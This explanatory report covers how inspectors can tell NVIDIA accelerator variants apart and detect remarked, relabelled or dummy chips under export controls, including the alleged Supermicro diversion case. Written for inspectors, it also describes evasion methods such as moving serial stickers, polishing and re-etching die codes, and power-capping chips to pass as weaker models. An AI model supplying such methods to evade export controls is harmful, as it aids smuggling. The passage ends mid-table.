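# How to tell AI accelerator models apart and detect remarked or counterfeit chips

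## What an inspector must establish about a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, chiefly the multiplication of large matrices. Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs). The best-known series is NVIDIA's, which includes the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and their successors. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the more powerful models to China. NVIDIA responded with export-compliant variants, whose capability it reduced to fall under the thresholds in force when it designed them. The original models and these variants look alike and often contain the same silicon, but they differ greatly in capability and in where their makers may ship them.

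Several proposals would send inspectors into data centers to check which chips are there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes visits at which inspectors compare the number and serial numbers of the chips on site with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar step for treaties, in which inspectors read the chips' unique identifiers and count the chips. Both procedures establish how many objects are in the building and how they are labeled, but not whether an object with an H100's serial number is an H100. It could be a weaker product, an export-compliant variant, an older chip with new markings, or a dummy with no working silicon.

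### Die, package, module and server

The die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. It is large by industry standards, measuring 826 mm² in the A100 and 814 mm² in the H100, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The manufacturer mounts the die on a substrate, beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold the data the die processes. The die, memory stacks and substrate make up the package, which technicians handle as one part.

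The package sits on a module, a circuit board that feeds it power and plugs into a server. NVIDIA's data-center modules come in two main shapes. An SXM module lies flat on a baseboard, which usually carries eight of them. A PCIe card goes into the same kind of slot as a desktop graphics card. NVIDIA's fast connections, called NVLink, let the modules in a server exchange data directly and share the work on one neural network.

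The basic difficulty of the inspection is that an owner's inventory normally lists modules or whole servers, while most of what distinguishes one model from another is inside them, in the package and the die.

### How one die becomes several products

A die of this size almost always has a few defects. Designers therefore build it out of many identical processor units and plan to sell products with some of them disabled. After fabrication, the maker tests each die, notes which units work and how fast they run, and sorts the dies into products accordingly, a process called binning. The maker then sets fuses, one-time-programmable elements on the die that permanently record settings such as which units are off. Fuses can also store a chip's identity. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor's *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* describes how makers use laser or electrical fuses to write a unique number into each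 chip after fabrication.

The A100's full die design has 128 processor units, but the product has 108 enabled. The design also has room for six memory stacks, and the A100 uses five.

NVIDIA sells the die of the next generation, the GH100, in more configurations. The full design has 144 units, of which the SXM version of the H100 uses 132. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) lists 114 for the PCIe version of the H800, a variant for the Chinese market. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the H20, a later variant for the same market, about 41% fewer units than the H100, which works out to 78. Few dies can have lost that many units to defects, so NVIDIA probably disabled mostly working units to make the H20.

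Published cache sizes suggest that the H20 and H100 are configured differently at the factory. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* gives the H20 60 MB of second-level cache, the on-die store between the processor units and the memory stacks. The H100 has 50 MB, as does the H800 card in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture*. Blowing a fuse can disable cache but cannot restore it. If these figures are right, nobody can make an H20 by blowing more fuses in a finished H100, because some of the cache that the H20 uses is already disabled in the H100.

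A maker can also get several products from one die by varying the memory. NVIDIA sold the A100 with 40 GB and later with 80 GB. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but uses the same die. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists both as GH100. Firmware, the maker's software that runs on the chip, can restrict a product further without removing any circuits, as discussed in the section on limits.

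The H100, H800, H20 and H200 all start from the same design, so an inspector who could see the bare die would know the chip's generation but not its model.

### The variants compared

The table lists the main variants in SXM form, the form usually used in large installations. Throughput is the peak rate of operations on 16-bit numbers, in trillions per second (TFLOPS). Link bandwidth is each chip's total NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions.

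| Model | Die | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit throughput | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | GA100 | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | 600 GB/s |
| A800 (80 GB) | GA100 | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 312 TFLOPS | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | GH100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989.5 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | GH100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989.5 TFLOPS | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | GH100 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 148 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s |
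| H200 | GH100 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 989.5 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | two Blackwell dies | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | about 2,250 TFLOPS | 1,800 GB/s |

The rows are not equally well sourced. The performance figures for the A100, H100 and H200 come from NVIDIA's A100 data sheet, H100 data sheet and H200 specifications. The A800 and H800 rows repeat the A100 and H100 figures but change the link bandwidth to 400 GB/s, the value commonly given in trade and technical accounts. An inspector should seek NVIDIA's confirmation of that value. It is plausible, because NVIDIA (2020) describes the A100's 600 GB/s as the sum of 12 links, or 50 GB/s each, and eight such links would carry 400 GB/s.

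The H20's specifications are harder to confirm. A would-be buyer who asked for the official data sheet on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to try the sales team. The values above come from *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, which reports that vendor and third-party sources agree on them. Viperatech, a reseller, lists the same values in *Nvidia HGX H20*. Resellers copy from each other, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

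The B200 is a Blackwell-generation chip with two dies in one package. Its memory and throughput figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, and its link bandwidth comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A brochure from the server maker GIGABYTE allows a rough check of the memory and link bandwidth. It lists 130 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and up to 13.5 TB of HBM for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Dividing by 72 gives 1.8 TB/s of link bandwidth per chip, which matches the table, and 187.5 GB of memory, which is below the table's 192 GB. The memory figures agree if GIGABYTE counted 1,024 GB to the terabyte, since 72 times 192 GB is then exactly 13.5 TB. NVIDIA's page for its eight-GPU boards already lists a newer generation, Rubin, with 2.3 TB of memory per board.

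A genuine chip can seem too slow when compared with such a table, because some published rates assume structured sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips numbers that the programmer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA's datasheets list the H100 and H200 at 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, with a footnote mark because the figure assumes sparsity. The rate for ordinary, dense arithmetic is half as high. Lenovo Press lists both rates for the H200, as 990 and 1,979. An inspector who measures a genuine H200 on dense arithmetic should therefore expect no more than about half of NVIDIA's listed figure.

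A chip's specifications also depend on the form of its module. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the PCIe version of the H100 at 1,513 TFLOPS with sparsity (about 756 without), 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 600 GB/s of links, all well below the SXM version. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* describes a PCIe H800 with 80 GB of memory at 2,039 GB/s. An inspector who compared it with the SXM H100 could mistake that normal PCIe bandwidth for a sign that the memory had been crippled. The owner therefore has to declare the module's form and memory as well, because "H100" alone is too vague to test.

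### Why no single figure ranks them

The H20 has 15% of the H100's throughput but 19% more memory bandwidth, so which chip is stronger depends on the work. Training a large model depends mostly on throughput, and the H20 is poor at it. Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip must read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token (a word or part of a word) and does very little arithmetic on each weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates tokens per second for a single request by dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 GB, an A100's 2.0 TB/s allows about 14 tokens per second. The same formula gives about 24 for an H100's bandwidth and 29 for an H20's. (The model would not fit in the memory of any of the three, so only the ratio matters.) The H20's advantage shrinks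 when a server handles many requests together, since it then does more arithmetic per byte read. But the ratio agrees with a claim by the think tank IFP, which argued in 2025 for stopping H20 sales to China and put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, the running of trained models.

The H800 has the same throughput and memory as the H100. The main cut is to the bandwidth of the links between chips, which matters when many chips must exchange results during training but hardly at all when one chip works alone. IFP calls the H800 "a slightly modified version" of the H100 and says it was on sale for nearly seven months before the US blocked it.

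AMD's MI308X follows the same pattern as NVIDIA's H20. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* reports that the MI308X keeps the full MI300X's memory, memory bandwidth, links and power but cuts 16-bit throughput from 1,307 to 233 TFLOPS. Dividing throughput by memory bandwidth gives 44 operations per byte read for the MI308X and 37 for the H20, against 247 for the MI300X and about 295 for the H100. These two compliant chips therefore share a very low ratio, but the H800, whose links were cut, does not have it.

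The specification an inspector checks determines which substitutions they can detect. Memory capacity distinguishes an H200 from an H100, but not an H100 from an H800. Throughput easily distinguishes an H20 from an H100, but it is identical for the H100, H800 and H200. To tell an H800 from an H100 by performance, the inspector needs at least two connected modules, because the difference appears only in the traffic between them.

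### Total processing performance

Export law still relies on a performance figure, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The peak rate used is the one for dense computation. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely by working on shorter, less precise numbers. BIS introduced TPP in October 2023, and the legal definition is in a technical note to the control-list entries for advanced chips (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*).

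For the H200 at 16 bits, half of the sparse 1,979 is 989.5, and

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

At 8 bits the dense rate doubles to 1,979 and the bit length halves, so the product is again 15,832. The same calculation gives 2,368 for the H20, 4,992 for the A100 and about 36,000 for the B200. The H100 and H800 have the same TPP as the H200, 15,832, because TPP does not depend on memory or links.

In 2025, when the controls rested on TPP and performance density (TPP divided by die area), IFP objected that they ignored memory bandwidth and proposed adding it as a parameter. A rule that BIS issued in January 2026 uses it. As Mortlock and colleagues describe the rule, BIS reviews licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions and the B200 meets neither. An inspector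 who made the sparsity mistake would calculate the H200's TPP as 1,979 × 16 = 31,664 and wrongly place it above the TPP limit.

The rule also requires a test similar to the inspection discussed here. An independent American laboratory must test a representative sample and confirm that the chips have the capabilities stated in the application. Applicants report TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power. The first four correspond to the performance columns of the table. But the laboratory tests chips before export, and the exporter wants a licence, so it has a strong incentive to supply good samples. An inspector in a data center examines chips after export, and their owner may have something to hide.

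### Two directions of deception

Suppose an owner has declared 1,000 H100s and moved 300 of them to a place where the law does not allow them. To hide their absence during a count, the owner fills the gaps with something cheaper that has to pass inspection only on the day of the visit. The substitutes could be weaker chips, such as A100s remarked as H100s, or empty modules.

In the reverse case, every chip is in place, but the owner declares 1,000 H100s as H20s. An inspector who only counts the chips will find nothing wrong. The declared TPP is about 2.4 million and the real TPP is 15.8 million, so the owner has concealed as much computing power as about 5,700 more H20s would supply. Under an agreement that caps computing power, this is the more valuable deception per chip, and the owner can use the concealed capacity as soon as the inspector leaves.

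When an inspector controls a speed test's program and clock, a high reading is strong evidence against a weaker substitute, but a low reading is only weak evidence against a disguised stronger chip, because a chip can run slower than its circuits allow but not faster. If a module declared as an H100 reaches 900 TFLOPS, it is not an A100, whatever its markings. If a module declared as an H20 reaches only 140, it could be an H20 or an H100 that its owner has throttled. To rule out a throttled H100, the inspector needs evidence about which circuits the chip contains and whether anyone could switch disabled ones back on.

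Power measurement has the same asymmetry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests comparing a data center's power draw with what would be expected from the type and number of its chips. An H20 has a limit of 400 W and an SXM H100 one of up to 700 W, so a hall of H100s disguised as H20s would draw noticeably more than expected at full load. However, NVIDIA's data sheet describes the H100's limit as configurable, and an owner can hide the difference by lowering it, though the chips then run somewhat slower. The expected draw is also calculated from the type of chip, which the inspector has yet to establish.

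### What the counterfeit literature covers

Electronics buyers have worried about counterfeit parts for much longer than arms-control researchers have. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, who are engineers, distinguish seven types, and *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, a longer 2014 survey by Guin, Huang and colleagues, uses the same seven. They had a buyer's risks in mind, such as early failure in a military system, so the list needs re-sorting for someone who checks an inventory.

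Remarked parts matter most. The counterfeiter sands or chemically strips off the original markings, coats the surface to hide the scratches, and prints the markings of another part. Forged documentation matters almost as much, because an inventory check begins with paper. Guin and colleagues point out that the documents may be genuine ones copied from a legitimate lot and attached to other parts, so an inspector who examines only the documents will find nothing wrong.

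Out-of-specification or defective parts are rejects that failed the maker's tests and reached the market anyway. Besides being likelier to break down, they make excellent dummies. A GH100 die that failed its tests would look right in an X-ray image while computing little or nothing, and an inspector could detect this only by powering it up.

Tampered parts are parts that have been altered, and *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* includes changes to firmware as well as to the die and package. In an inventory check, the relevant alteration is firmware that reports a false model name or lifts a limit the maker set, which is more modest than the backdoor people usually fear.

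Recycled parts are taken off old boards and sold as new. Every chip in a data center has been used, so wear matters only if it contradicts the record, for instance when a module supposedly installed last month shows years of use. Overproduced parts are made by a factory outside its contract with the designer. If sampled, an overproduced chip would pass as the declared model because it is physically that model. The problem is that the register would be missing chips that exist. Cloned parts are copies of a design obtained by reverse engineering or theft. An inspector can check for them last, because anyone passing off a cloned H100 would need a factory able to make something very like an H100, and would have little reason to use its output for decoys.

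Guin and colleagues attribute more than 80% of counterfeit incidents to recycled and remarked parts together. That figure comes from reports about electronic components in general from more than a decade ago, so it does not give a rate for AI accelerators. They describe raising a part's price as the main motive for remarking, and test laboratories developed their methods to detect parts marked as better than they are. A commercial counterfeiter has no reason to make an expensive chip pass for a cheap one, but an owner who declares H100s as H20s does. Experience from the parts trade therefore offers little direct evidence of how often inspectors would catch this kind of false declaration.

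## Serial numbers, labels and dummy servers

Manufacturers give every server and accelerator module a unique serial number. Most inspection proposals start by comparing these numbers with a declared list, which is quick, needs no instruments and can be done while the machines are running.

A server can have serial numbers on the box it came in, on its case, on each module and inside each chip. An owner could replace the eight H100 modules in a genuine server with weaker ones, and the number on the case would still match the list. To identify the chips, an inspector therefore has to read the numbers on the modules or inside the chips.

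The quality of the list matters as much. BIS already holds licence applications and export filings, but as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, these record cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today. US record-keeping rules do not generally require owners to keep inventory logs, although BIS does require logs and six-monthly reports from the operators it calls Data Center Validated End Users. For other operators, an inspector may have to work from the owner's own list, and an owner who writes both the list and the labels can make them match whatever is in the racks. The maker's sales records would be better, because they show which model was sold under each serial number. With those records, an inspector would at least catch an owner who declared H100s as H20s and left the original labels on.

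### The inspection, step by step

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out an on-site inspection in four steps:

1. Before the visit, the company sends in the export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors and supplies their credentials.
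2. On site, the inspectors check the count and serial numbers against BIS's records. They read the numbers on a random sample of devices and review the site's own rack inventory or equipment database.
3. They photograph the equipment they have checked, recording the time and place of each picture, and take screenshots of the matching inventory records. All of this goes into a BIS database under the facility's name.
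4. They write a report that lists the chips and numbers verified, any discrepancies and the explanations for them, and recommends further review or enforcement where needed. BIS can draw on it when a licence comes up for renewal.

BIS could carry out these visits itself or leave them to accredited auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. The visits could be scheduled or unannounced.

Only the second step and the photographs involve the hardware, and there the inspectors mostly read labels. The paper rates on-site inspection as highly effective and a check of export documents alone as having low effectiveness. The high rating seems right if the owner has moved the chips and left empty racks, but too high if the owner has filled the racks with something else. A footnote also notes that owners may be able to forge serial numbers. The paper proposes using the numbers as a screen and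 then confirming the chip's identity by attestation, in which a powered-on chip signs a statement with a key from its maker.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, because data centers replace broken chips. The paper cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs per year. At that rate, a hall of 2,000 chips would have about nine new serial numbers a year. If nobody had updated the list for a year, a random sample of 100 chips would include at least one replacement a little over a third of the time. One unlisted number with a repair record is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but ten in the same sample would be very hard to explain by repairs.

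### The Supermicro-linked case

A criminal case made public in March 2026 concerns large-scale label forgery. The main source is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which includes a note that readers should treat every fact in it as an allegation. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* gives further details from the indictment, which are also allegations.

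Prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has called the company a victim.

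According to the indictment, a firm in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. The indictment names the B200, H100 and H200 GPUs. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

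As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also say that Chang helped manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

An auditor would also expect to see servers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines, where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025.

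The Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, carried out a post-shipment verification in December 2025, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies in a warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, and then put the dummies back in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

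The source of the stickers is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the hair dryer was used to remove serial numbers from the real servers and transfer them to the dummies. The Justice Department mentions only stickers on boxes and dummies. The source matters to an inspector because a genuine sticker on a dummy would pass any examination of its paper and print, but a copy might not. Since some of the dummies had already been used in August, the two men may also have been changing the numbers to match a different list.

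Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea makes the outline of the scheme more credible, but it does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang, and the press reports do not make clear which details he admitted.

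Supermicro's independent directors announced in August 2026 that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. Gerut notes that the company released few details. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* describes a later investigation in Singapore into possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes.

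### What would have exposed a replica

The published accounts describe the staging in more detail than the two checks. Neither the Justice Department's release nor Nonproarchive's summary mentions anyone opening a server or switching one on during either visit. The alleged preparations suggest that the conspirators expected visitors to examine the number of boxes and servers, their outward appearance, the numbers on them and, in the company's audits, whether the leases looked adequate. None of that shows that a server works or has any GPUs in it.

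The August audit is very unlikely to have exposed the dummy servers, because some were allegedly used again in December. It is unclear whether the December staging fooled the Commerce officer, since prosecutors describe it only as an attempt to pass the inspection.

Opening the case takes a few minutes and would have exposed a hollow shell. It is less conclusive against a careful replica, because the GPU packages in a real server sit under large heat sinks. An inspector who lifts the lid sees mostly metal and cabling, which a forger can imitate. Removing one module and its heat sink would show whether there is a package underneath, but it would put a working server out of service for a while.

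Switching a server on would have been enough to identify a dummy in this case, since the prosecutors said the dummies did not work. The inspector would not have had to try many. If 300 of 1,000 servers were dummies, ten picked at random would include at least one dummy about 97% of the time. The inspector must choose which servers to test, though, because an owner with a few real ones would offer those.

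The test is harder to run in a warehouse because the eight H100 modules in one server can draw up to 5.6 kW at full load, more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. Starting the server takes much less power, and the inspector could also have a few machines moved to a site with an adequate supply. After the Supermicro case, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* advised inspectors to physically check that equipment works, examine stickers for tampering, and compare the company's representatives with the credentials it sent in advance.

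Once inspectors routinely turn servers on, a forger can put a cheap computer in the shell to light the front panel and show a plausible start-up screen. Inspectors then have to make the GPUs do measurable work.

An inspector can also catch the substitution by checking whether the site could run the declared equipment. In a separate case reported by Focus Taiwan, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that resellers hid that the declared site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for the 130 servers they had ordered. If each server held eight GPUs drawing 700 W, the GPUs alone would have needed about 730 kW, which an inspector can compare with the site's power contract. The suppliers' rules already called for a site inspection for any order above eight servers. In the Supermicro-linked case, an auditor could have checked the supposed leases by visiting the halls or calling the landlord.

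None of these steps would have helped if the auditor was in on the scheme, as the word "friendly" implies. A server maker's own audit is vulnerable to this because some of its staff gain from the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also proposes random return requests, which move the examination away from the site and the people who prepared it. BIS would name particular serial numbers, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to produce them in time, but could send replicas or other chips with the right numbers attached. The paper warns of both and recommends training the receiving staff to recognize them. If the staff check only the labels, the owner can pass with the same stickers that work in a warehouse.

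### Stickers, engravings and stored numbers

A serial number is better evidence of an object's identity when it is harder to move to another object.

Stickers are the easiest identifier to move. If the allegations are right, warm air was enough to loosen the adhesive, and two people could relabel a batch of servers before a visit. Makers can make labels harder to move by using ones that tear or leave a visible pattern when peeled. A forger can still print new ones, and an inspector who has never handled a genuine label will struggle to recognize a good copy. A damaged label doesn't prove tampering either, since a technician may have replaced a cover during a repair.

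An engraved number cannot be peeled off. To move it, someone has to move the part that carries it, such as a cover plate, or grind the existing number off another part and engrave the new one there. Grinding tends to leave traces. Copying the number is much easier, because anyone with an engraving machine and a blank plate can make a second part with the same number. Engraving therefore protects well against reuse of a marked part under a new number, but poorly against a replica made from scratch.

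A number the maker has written into fuses on the die is the hardest to move to another chip, because the fuses are part of the silicon. A dummy without a working chip cannot return such a number. A number stored in a rewritable memory chip elsewhere on the module is less secure, because someone with the right equipment may be able to change it.

An inspector reads a stored number on a screen, after it has passed through the module's firmware and the server's software. An owner who controls either can make the screen show any number on the list. Starting the server from the inspector's own drive removes the owner's operating system but leaves the firmware in place. Only an identifier that the chip signs with a secret key directly addresses this problem.

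Comparing all the numbers with each other is more useful than reading any one of them. If someone moves a sticker from an H100 module to an A100 module, the number on the sticker won't match the one stored in the A100 module unless they have also tampered with the firmware or the memory. The comparison takes little effort once the server is running.

### What a match proves

If a serial number is missing from the list or appears on two modules, the inspector can ask for an explanation. A central registry would make duplicates easier to find, because it could show that modules in different countries have the same number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes such a registry but describes cooperation from all foreign governments and re-exporters as doubtful.

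A match is much less informative. If every dummy bears a listed number and the genuine unit is kept out of sight, label matching has a sensitivity of zero, meaning it has no chance of flagging a chip that really has been substituted. Reading every label instead of a sample does not raise the sensitivity, because a match confirms only that the number on the label is on the list.

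## Markings on the package and the die

Chip makers print or engrave a marking on each chip, separate from the labels on the surrounding module and server. To fake this marking, a forger has to work on the chip's surface, which takes more skill than moving a sticker and often leaves traces. An inspector can look for those traces and check whether the marking makes sense.

### How to read a marking

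NVIDIA's best-documented markings are on its consumer graphics cards, because repairers and reviewers take the cards apart and publish photographs. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched in October 2022, has a die marked AD102-300-A1. The code has three fields:

- AD102 is the die design. "AD" stands for Ada Lovelace, NVIDIA's name for that generation, and 102 is its largest die.
- 300 is the product that NVIDIA made from the die by binning.
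- A1 is the revision of the silicon, which changes when NVIDIA corrects the design.

The middle field matters most for export controls. NVIDIA also made the RTX 4090 D, a slower version for the Chinese market, and hardware databases list its die as AD102-250. Both products use the same die design, so someone passing one off as the other would have to change only two digits.

The dies also carry production data. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) describes a forger's imitation of this data, "TW 3043E2". TW is presumably Taiwan. The four digits are a date code, normally the year followed by the week, so 3043 means week 43 of 2030. The final E2 is probably an internal production code. Chips usually also have a lot code, which lets the maker trace the die to its batch of wafers.

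Genuine RTX 4090 dies also have a small machine-readable two-dimensional code, which TechSpot calls a QR code. If the code is unique to each chip, NVIDIA could look up which product it made from that die. Finding the same code on two chips would then prove copying, even without NVIDIA's records.

The markings on data-center accelerators are harder to decode. If NVIDIA marks these chips as it marks its consumer chips, the first field distinguishes an A100 from an H100, but only the middle field distinguishes an H100 from an H20, which has the same GH100 die. The inspector then needs a list that matches middle numbers to products. Enthusiast databases give some of these numbers but are a poor basis for accusing an owner of fraud, so NVIDIA would have to supply the list, preferably with photographs of genuine packages from different production periods, since fonts and layouts can change.

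### Getting to the die

None of these markings is visible in a working server. The H100's package has no lid, so the heat sink presses on the bare die and memory stacks through a layer of thermal compound, a paste or pad that conducts heat. To read the markings, a technician has to shut down the server, unscrew the heat sink and wipe off the compound. After the inspector photographs the markings, the technician applies new compound, refits the heat sink with even pressure and tests the module under load.

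In a liquid-cooled system, a cold plate, which is a metal block with coolant running through it, replaces the heat sink. The technician may also have to disconnect the plate from the coolant loop and check for leaks after refitting it.

The lost computing time is fairly cheap. Suppose an inspector samples 100 modules, each in a different server with eight GPUs. An operator that shuts down each server for two hours loses 1,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is $4,800, much less than the price of one H100. The loss is larger if the servers are working together on one training run, since stopping one can interrupt the others.

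Damage is a bigger worry. Bare silicon is brittle, and removing or refitting a heat sink at an angle can chip or crack the die. Badly applied thermal compound can make the chip overheat weeks later. The operator may also lose the maker's warranty unless the maker has approved the procedure. An inspection agreement therefore needs to settle who does the work and who pays for a broken module.

Inspectors can reduce the cost by examining modules that technicians have already removed for repair. But the owner can influence which modules those are, so they cannot replace a random sample. The inspector also needs to watch a module from the moment it is chosen, because the owner could swap it during the shutdown.

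### What remarking does to a surface

Most research on remarking concerns chips in moulded packages, in which black epoxy encloses the die. Counterfeiters may sand off the old marking. Guin and colleagues describe another method, microblasting, in which compressed air drives a fine powder, such as aluminium oxide or sodium bicarbonate, against the surface. Counterfeiters then hide the damage with an epoxy coating that hardens under heat or ultraviolet light, according to Tehranipoor (2018) in *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance*.

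Each step of remarking can leave evidence. Sanding produces parallel scratches and removes the epoxy's moulded texture. Coatings can partly fill the small round cavities that the mould leaves in a package, or differ in color from its sides. Sometimes the old marking remains faintly visible under the new one, which inspectors call a ghost marking. A cheap laser can burn the edges of the letters.

A bare die has no epoxy on top, so the counterfeiter polishes the old code off the silicon itself and etches a new one with a laser. Guin and colleagues mention remarked dies only briefly, and most of the evidence they describe is on packages and the metal leads that connect them to a board.

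### Tests for a remarked surface

An inspector first uses a microscope to look for scratches, residue and ghost markings, and to check the shape, spacing and depth of the letters. Tehranipoor gives a range of 3 to 100 times magnification, with part of the sample examined at 40 times or more. Because microblasting leaves a finer texture, Guin and colleagues recommend using at least 200 times magnification to detect it, or a scanning electron microscope, which can take several hours per part. Laboratories can also look for leftover blasting powder by measuring how the surface absorbs or scatters light.

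Inspectors use solvents to test whether a marking or coating comes off. The mildest tests check only the marking. *Marking Permanency* (2011), from the semiconductor standards body JEDEC, describes a tape test and a solvent test for chips with ink markings. Stronger solvents attack the coating underneath. Tehranipoor lists acetone, 1-methyl-2-pyrrolidinone and a commercial epoxy remover, which the laboratory applies in turn to the same three parts. In a scrape test, the inspector draws a blade across the surface to check for a coating, which tends to flake or peel, unlike solid moulded epoxy.

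An inspector can check date codes without equipment. A week number above 53 is impossible, and so is a date in the future. An H100 with a 2020 date code would also be suspect, because NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022. The inspector can also compare the die's date with the dates on the memory and circuit board, and with the owner's purchase record, since the die must predate the module's shipment. These checks catch careless forgers, but not one who copies the full marking of a genuine chip from the right period.

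The number of parts to examine depends on how rare the fakes are. Tehranipoor gives a sample of 116 parts for 90% confidence that no more than 2% of a lot is bad, plus three more parts for solvent and other tests. If 2% of a large lot is bad, the chance that 116 random parts are all good is 0.98 to the power of 116, or about 10%. The sample size assumes that the inspector recognizes every bad part. If the inspector recognizes only half, the chance of finding none rises to about 31%.

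That assumption is doubtful for expensive chips. Tehranipoor's slides predict that counterfeiters will work hard on costly parts such as microprocessors and memory, and that physical inspection will then be nearly useless. A data-center accelerator costs far more than most of the chips he had in mind.

### Comparison with a genuine chip

Many of these tests are easier when the inspector can compare the suspect chip with a reference sample, a chip known to be genuine. An inspector who has never seen a real H100 die cannot tell whether the font is wrong or the surface too shiny. Good photographs can partly replace the sample for checking lettering and layout, but they are less useful for texture and color, which look different depending on the lighting and camera.

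If no genuine part is available, Guin and colleagues suggest comparing parts from the same lot with each other. Their advice is for X-ray images, but it applies equally to surfaces. In a data center, this could reveal a few substitutes among many genuine modules, but it would fail if the owner had replaced every module with the same fake.

A photograph of a genuine package is most useful for checking features that a forger cannot easily change, such as the capacitor layout. A GPU package has dozens of tiny capacitors soldered to the substrate around the die to steady its power supply. Their positions depend on the wiring inside the substrate, which in turn depends on the die. A forger can etch a new code on an old die in minutes, but would need a new substrate with different wiring to move the capacitors convincingly. Comparing the layout with the photograph is therefore a quick and fairly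 strong test.

The capacitor layout identifies the package design, so it can expose an older die marked as a newer one, such as an A100 marked as an H100. It probably cannot distinguish an H100 from an H800, because NVIDIA has little reason to design a new substrate when it only reduces the link bandwidth. If the H20 also uses the H100's substrate, an owner could polish a genuine H100 die, etch an H20 code on it, and still pass an inspection of the capacitor layout.

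### Which tests still work on bare silicon

| Test | Moulded plastic package | Bare silicon die |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopy of the surface | Reveals sanding, coatings and ghost markings | Works, but a good polish leaves little to see |
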